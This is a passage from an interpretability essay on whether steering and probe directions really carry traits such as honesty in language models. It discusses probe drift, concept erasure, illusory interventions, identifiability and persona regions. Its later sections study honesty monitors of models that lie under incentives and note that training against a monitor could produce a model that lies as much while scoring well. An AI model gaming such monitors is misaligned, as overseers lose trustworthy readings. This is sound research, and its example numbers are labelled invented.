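Another explanation is that the probe tracks the answer the model is expected to give. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports evidence for this from Qwen2.5-7B. The output of a truthfulness probe, fitted at the first turn and left unchanged, changed with the answer the model kept after the user's next message, though this is only a correlation. The role and the expected answer usually coincide, so the argument and the stories fit this explanation too. The robust probe is evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, because that probe had to identify facts on opposite day, when the expected answers were false. But it may have learned to discount that one unusual instruction and still track the answer the model would otherwise give.

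Declaring opposite day at the end of the chakras conversation would help separate the two explanations. The character would still believe that chakras are real, but the expected answer would be that they are not. If the robust probe scored the character's view as factual, its score would depend on the role, or at least on something other than the expected answer.

If the expected-answer explanation is right, persona vectors could have the same problem, because researchers extract them by asking a model for a trait and keeping the replies that show it. A vector for care could partly represent giving the kind of reply the prompt calls for, which would make it unreliable whenever a conversation called for cold replies. Including examples in which a model shows care against its instructions would make the vector more robust, but the opposite-day result suggests that adding one kind of counterexample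 may not be enough.

What the direction represents might also change. A complete change is unlikely in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, because the same direction still identified general facts while it failed on chakras. But context can change which direction best separates true statements from false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares truth directions for statements with and without added context. The two directions were almost orthogonal in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never matched completely. Poulis and colleagues found that asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost orthogonal to the original in the early and middle layers. But the original probes for simple facts and their negations failed sharply only at certain layers, so a large change in the best direction does not always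 make the old one useless.

If the direction that represents a trait changes during a conversation, researchers would have to extract the vector again as the conversation continues. Detecting or steering the trait successfully in a short prompt would be weak evidence that the same vector works at the fiftieth message. Researchers could measure how long a vector remains usable by extracting vectors at several points in a conversation and testing each one at the other points.

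For some features closer to traits, a direction measured once remains fairly reliable during a conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, using conversations in which instructions set the feature high or low. From the second turn to the tenth, the probes still gave higher readings for the high setting than for the low one in all 32 combinations of model and feature, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. But the gap was about a quarter smaller than at the first turn for interest and impulsivity. The average reading for wellbeing also fell by 0.63 standard deviations over the ten turns, mostly between the first two. A threshold set at the first turn could therefore misclassify later replies even though the direction still ranks them correctly.

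## What would show that a direction is how a model carries a trait?

A direction can give reliable readings of a trait throughout a conversation and still be a by-product of it. To show that a model carries honesty along a direction, researchers would need evidence that the model's ordinary honesty depends on that direction and that no alternative explains it equally well. The table lists the available tests from least to most demanding.

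| Test | What passing it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding: a probe predicts the trait on new examples of the same kind | The layer contains linearly readable information that goes with the trait | Whether the probe reads the trait or something that accompanies it, such as an instruction |
| Transfer: the same probe works in new kinds of situation | The information is not specific to one dataset | Whether later layers use it |
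| Controlled steering: the vector changes behaviour more than random vectors of the same length | Activity along the direction can produce the trait | Whether the model normally produces the trait this way |
| Ablation in unprompted behaviour: removing the direction removes the trait | The model's ordinary behaviour depends on something along the direction | Whether other directions matter as much |
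| Rivals: other directions and nonlinear readouts add nothing | The direction is the best candidate tested | Candidates that nobody has tested |

Most of the vectors in earlier sections passed a test of decoding or steering, but probes for deception often failed to transfer. A vector can fail an easier test and still pass a harder one. For example, Luikham's best vectors for steering deception came from a token where a probe barely did better than guessing.

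### Reading a trait and erasing it

Many directions can reveal a trait, but removing one well-chosen direction erases all linearly readable information about a yes-or-no label. The three-number example from the first section, where the difference-in-means direction was v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), shows this.

| Reply | Activation | First number removed | v ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 6, 1) | (0, 6, 1) | (−0.32, 0.24, 1) |
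| Honest | (6, 4, 3) | (0, 4, 3) | (1.92, −1.44, 3) |
| Dishonest | (1, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 3) | (−0.32, 0.24, 3) |
| Dishonest | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1.92, −1.44, 1) |

Removing the first number has little effect, because the second also separates honest replies from dishonest ones. Ablating v gives both groups the same average, (0.8, −0.6, 2), so no weighted sum can separate them.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds in general. For any convex measure of error, such as cross-entropy, a constant guess does as well on average as the best linear classifier exactly when every group has the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A weighted sum's average over a group equals its value at the group's average activation, and with a convex measure, the average error is at least as large as the error at the average. A classifier therefore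 does no better than it would if every activation were replaced by its group's average. If those averages are identical, the classifier would give every group the same output, so it could not beat a constant guess.

With two groups, an eraser only has to remove the difference in means, δ. Belrose and colleagues also found the eraser that changes activations least. If μ is the overall average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together, their formula for two groups reduces to

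h′ = h − [r·(h − μ) / (r·δ)] δ, where r = Σ⁻¹δ

The eraser measures the activation along r but subtracts along δ, so even the best erasure of a single label can involve two directions. It also moves activations to their average rather than to zero, which avoids a problem with ordinary ablation.

The theorem has several limits:

- It does not cover nonlinear information. In the last column of the table, multiplying (first number − 0.8) by (third number − 2) gives a positive result for honest replies and a negative one for dishonest replies.
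- It concerns average error, not ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that groups with equal averages can still have an informative AUROC. If one group scores 3, −1, −1 and −1 and the other scores 0 four times, both average 0, but a member of the second group outranks a member of the first 75% of the time.
- It applies to the data as a whole. If lying raises a value by 1 in medicine and lowers it by 1 in law, the overall averages match although each subject still has a readable difference. This may be why Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing two truth directions.
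- It covers one layer at a time. Later layers may make the information linearly readable again, so Belrose and colleagues erase it at each layer in turn, refitting the eraser every time.

The theorem guarantees that erasure will succeed for any two-group label, so success is not evidence that a trait has one direction. The change in the model's behaviour after erasure is more informative. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older, cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

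Erasure and probing can also give conflicting evidence about where a model uses information. In BERT, an older language model, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes for it were most accurate at earlier layers.

### Effects that are too large

An intervention can change behaviour through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

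If we run the network on x = 1 but copy in the activation's value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third number, which actually carries the input, hasn't changed. The direction seems to carry the input because the copied value came from the disconnected first number and affected the output through the dormant second one.

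Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands over some milk, the model predicts that "Mary" receives it, partly by tracking which name came first. They trained a direction inside layer 8 so that copying its value from a sentence with the names in the other order would make the model favour "John". This removed 46.7% of the preference for the correct name, whereas copying all the activations in that part of the layer strengthened it by 8%. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, copying the rest removed only 13.5%.

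They consider the residual stream less prone to this illusion, which is reassuring for persona vectors. But their distinction between dormant and normal routes is disputable. They acknowledge that rotating the axes in the tiny network makes the supposedly illusory direction look like the real one.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general check by comparing a direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole activation from one run into another. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let w describe how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Copying the whole activation changes the output by about w·Δ, and the effects of copying the perpendicular parts of Δ separately add up to this total. With w = (1, −1) and Δ = (3, 2), copying the first coordinate changes the output by 3, copying the second changes it by −2, and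 copying both changes it by 1. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest of Δ changes the output in the opposite direction.

A direction trained to have a large effect often changes a model's answer more than replacing the whole input does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction for the sentiment of film reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the input did. Across fourteen models, training directions to match the effect of replacing the input, rather than to maximise their effect, removed most of the excess just before the output. An unusually strong effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates a trait especially well.

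A difference in means is less prone to this problem because computing it does not involve the output. But researchers partly reintroduce the problem when they choose the layer and steering strength that make the model express the trait most. They could check for the problem by copying whole activations from honest replies into dishonest ones at the same layer.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any account

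It seems fair to use nonlinear tools to look for a trait that might be curved, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed the danger of using them without limits. The paper studied causal abstraction, in which researchers propose a simple algorithm and look for a map between its variables and the network's activations. The algorithm counts as a description of the network if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the variable's counterpart in the network.

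They proved that any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, if the map can take any form and four other conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must give different inputs different activations, and must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the layers. Under these conditions, the map itself can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can recover the input from an activation, compute whatever variable the researcher proposed, and produce a new activation that leads to the desired answer.

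The experiments went further than the theorem by showing that flexible maps can also fit networks that cannot do the task. On a version of the Mary and John task, these maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples in language models with random weights. Linear maps came close only in a fully trained model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a flexible map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs, so transfer to new situations remains a useful test.

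Searching only for straight directions avoids the problem, but then the result cannot show that the trait is linear, because the researcher assumed it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. A practical compromise would be to keep nonlinear readouts small, test them on new kinds of deception, and train the same readouts on a network with random weights. Their results would count as evidence about the trained network only if they did better on it than on the random one.

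### Constraints that could single out one vector

Adding a null-space vector to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot determine a unique steering vector, though further constraints might. A method is identifiable here if it would recover the true factors given enough data, except for their order and scale.

One way to narrow the candidates is to accept only directions along which activations naturally vary. In the earlier example, where later layers responded to w = (1, 0.5, 0), the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 5) all had the same effect. If the third number never varied in practice, this constraint would exclude (1, 0, 5) but not the other two. It could also exclude the direction for a trait that the model rarely shows.

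Sparsity can narrow it further. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two. The method describes the difference between the two texts' activations with as few changes as possible.

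Suppose honesty has the direction (1, 0) and politeness (0, 1), and three pairs of texts differ by (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). Describing these differences takes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 changes along the true directions. It takes 6 along (1, 1) and (1, −1), two for each pair, so the true directions give the sparser description. If every pair differed in both traits by unequal amounts, as the third does, both descriptions would need two changes per pair, and we could not use sparsity to tell which directions were the true ones.

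Joshi and colleagues prove that their method recovers each concept's direction, up to order and scale, if the concepts are linear, their directions are linearly independent and the changes are varied enough. This holds even if the concepts are correlated, which matters for traits because honest people may also tend to be kind. But the result concerns the activation after the last layer, and they assume linearity rather than testing it.

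Results for ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on similar conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that features can be fully and uniquely recovered when two or more are almost never active at once. That is unrealistic for honesty, because an honest reply also has a topic, a tone and a language. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can rebuild activations equally well using different latents. For the solution to be nearly unique, latents that are active together must point in sufficiently different directions, and no two latents can always be active together.

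Another possible constraint is that traits vary independently in the data. Researchers could then look for them with methods that separate independent sources, but correlated traits would violate this assumption. Researchers could also keep only the features that predict honesty across many subjects, languages, characters and incentives, which would remove features specific to one kind of prompt. But as with jointly trained deception probes, a common direction can exist without a common mechanism, so the direction would also have to work in environments that weren't used to find it.

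In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) suggest independence, sparsity and invariance across environments as ways to recover a unique vector, but they did not test these methods. The theorems above guarantee a unique answer only if their assumptions about the network hold, and none of the theorems shows that they hold for a trait in a middle layer.

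### A hypothetical honesty vector

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher extracts an honesty vector from layer 16 of a model by instructing it to be honest or dishonest. Without any instruction, the model lies in 70% of conversations where lying would help it reach a goal and in 10% of those where it would not, a gap of 60 percentage points.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Decoding | AUROC of 0.98 on new questions with the same instructions |
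| Transfer | AUROC of 0.81 on uninstructed lies |
| Steering towards honesty | Lies fall from 70% to 40% where lying would help |
| Random vectors of the same length | Lies fall to 67% |
| Vectors from shuffled labels | Lies fall to 62% |
| Copying whole activations from honest replies | Lies fall to 50% |
| Erasing the vector's direction from layer 16 onwards | The gap shrinks from 60 to 45 points |
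| Erasing a random direction | The gap shrinks to 59 points |
| Erasing a rival direction, found from uninstructed lies | The gap shrinks to 40 points |
| Erasing both directions | The gap shrinks to 25 points |
| Small nonlinear readout after erasing both | AUROC of 0.85, against 0.52 in a network with random weights |

The vector passes the decoding test and partly passes the transfer test. Steering reduces lying by 30 points, but shuffled vectors account for 8 of them. Copying whole activations reduces lying by only 20 points, less than steering does, so the size of the steering effect is weak evidence of how well the vector isolates honesty.

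If the model decided whether to lie based only on its activation's value along this direction, erasing the direction should stop the incentive from affecting the decision and so close the gap. Instead, the gap shrinks by 15 points, a quarter of its size. Erasing the rival direction shrinks it by 20 points and erasing both shrinks it by 35, so the two seem to contribute separately. The nonlinear readout can still detect information about lying, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

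The researcher could reasonably conclude that the vector contributes to the model's honesty and is useful for steering it. The researcher could conclude that the vector is how the model carries honesty only if erasing it closed nearly all of the gap without damaging the model's factual knowledge. Erasing the rival afterwards should also make no difference, and the result should hold for kinds of deception that were not used to find the vector.

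### Could the vector be ground truth for the model's values?

An honesty vector gets its credibility from its agreement with labelled behaviour, so a developer can't treat it as ground truth that overrides the model's words and actions. If a model behaved honestly across many situations while its honesty reading stayed low, the low reading would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove hidden dishonesty.

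Individual readings would also be too unreliable for this role. If scores in the invented example follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.81 means a threshold that flags 5% of honest replies catches about 34% of lies. Among 10,000 replies, 100 of them lies, the monitor would flag about 34 lies and 495 honest replies, so only about one flag in sixteen would be correct. The flags could still help a developer decide which conversations to review.

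Training a model to score well on the honesty vector would make the vector even less reliable. A developer who rewarded high honesty readings might get a model that scores higher but is just as likely to lie. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model prevented from encoding a concept linearly during training would learn to encode it nonlinearly. An honesty vector is therefore better used as a measure or control than as a standard of truth, and developers should keep testing it against the choices the model makes when honesty has a downside.

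### Whose values would the vector measure?

Even an accurate vector might describe a character's values rather than the model's. Beckmann and Butlin ask which part of a language model, if any, would count as one mind. They argue that a persona, a stable character with coherent beliefs and values, corresponds to a region of activation space rather than a single persona vector. Activations fluctuate from token to token, so a persona must allow a range of positions along several vectors. Two characters could be equally honest and differ in everything else, so an honesty vector alone could not tell them apart.

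Beckmann and Butlin take three candidates for a mind seriously and do not choose between them. The first is everything the model does in a single conversation. The second is the part of a conversation during which activations stay in one persona's region, so a conversation could contain several minds, one after another. The third is the set of mechanisms in the model that are active whenever a persona is, so one mind could take part in many conversations. One reason to identify minds with personas is that a persona's values are more coherent than those of a whole conversation, in which a helpful assistant may turn into something else. However, a new persona keeps access to what the model processed under the old one, which looks more like one individual whose character has changed.

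Earlier work describes a direction that tracks how strongly a model prefers a task. For the default assistant, readings were high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. Under an evil persona, readings for phishing became high. In both cases, the direction measured the preferences of whichever persona was active.

Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They moved the stored activations for the model's earlier replies towards the assistant persona and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the edited model called itself a language model in all ten trials, while the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten. The words of a conversation therefore do not fully determine the persona. In another test, readings on the user's messages hardly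 depended on which persona the model used in its replies, so a monitor that averaged over the whole conversation would mix the model's character with its representation of the user.

There is still little evidence that personas occupy separate regions. Beckmann and Butlin identify only three candidates: the assistant, the evil persona and the one that claims to be conscious. They call the evidence for these partial. If personas blend gradually into one another, there may be no clear boundary between one set of values and the next. In either case, a developer who reports a model's honesty reading should also report which persona the model had adopted and how the reading changes when it adopts others.
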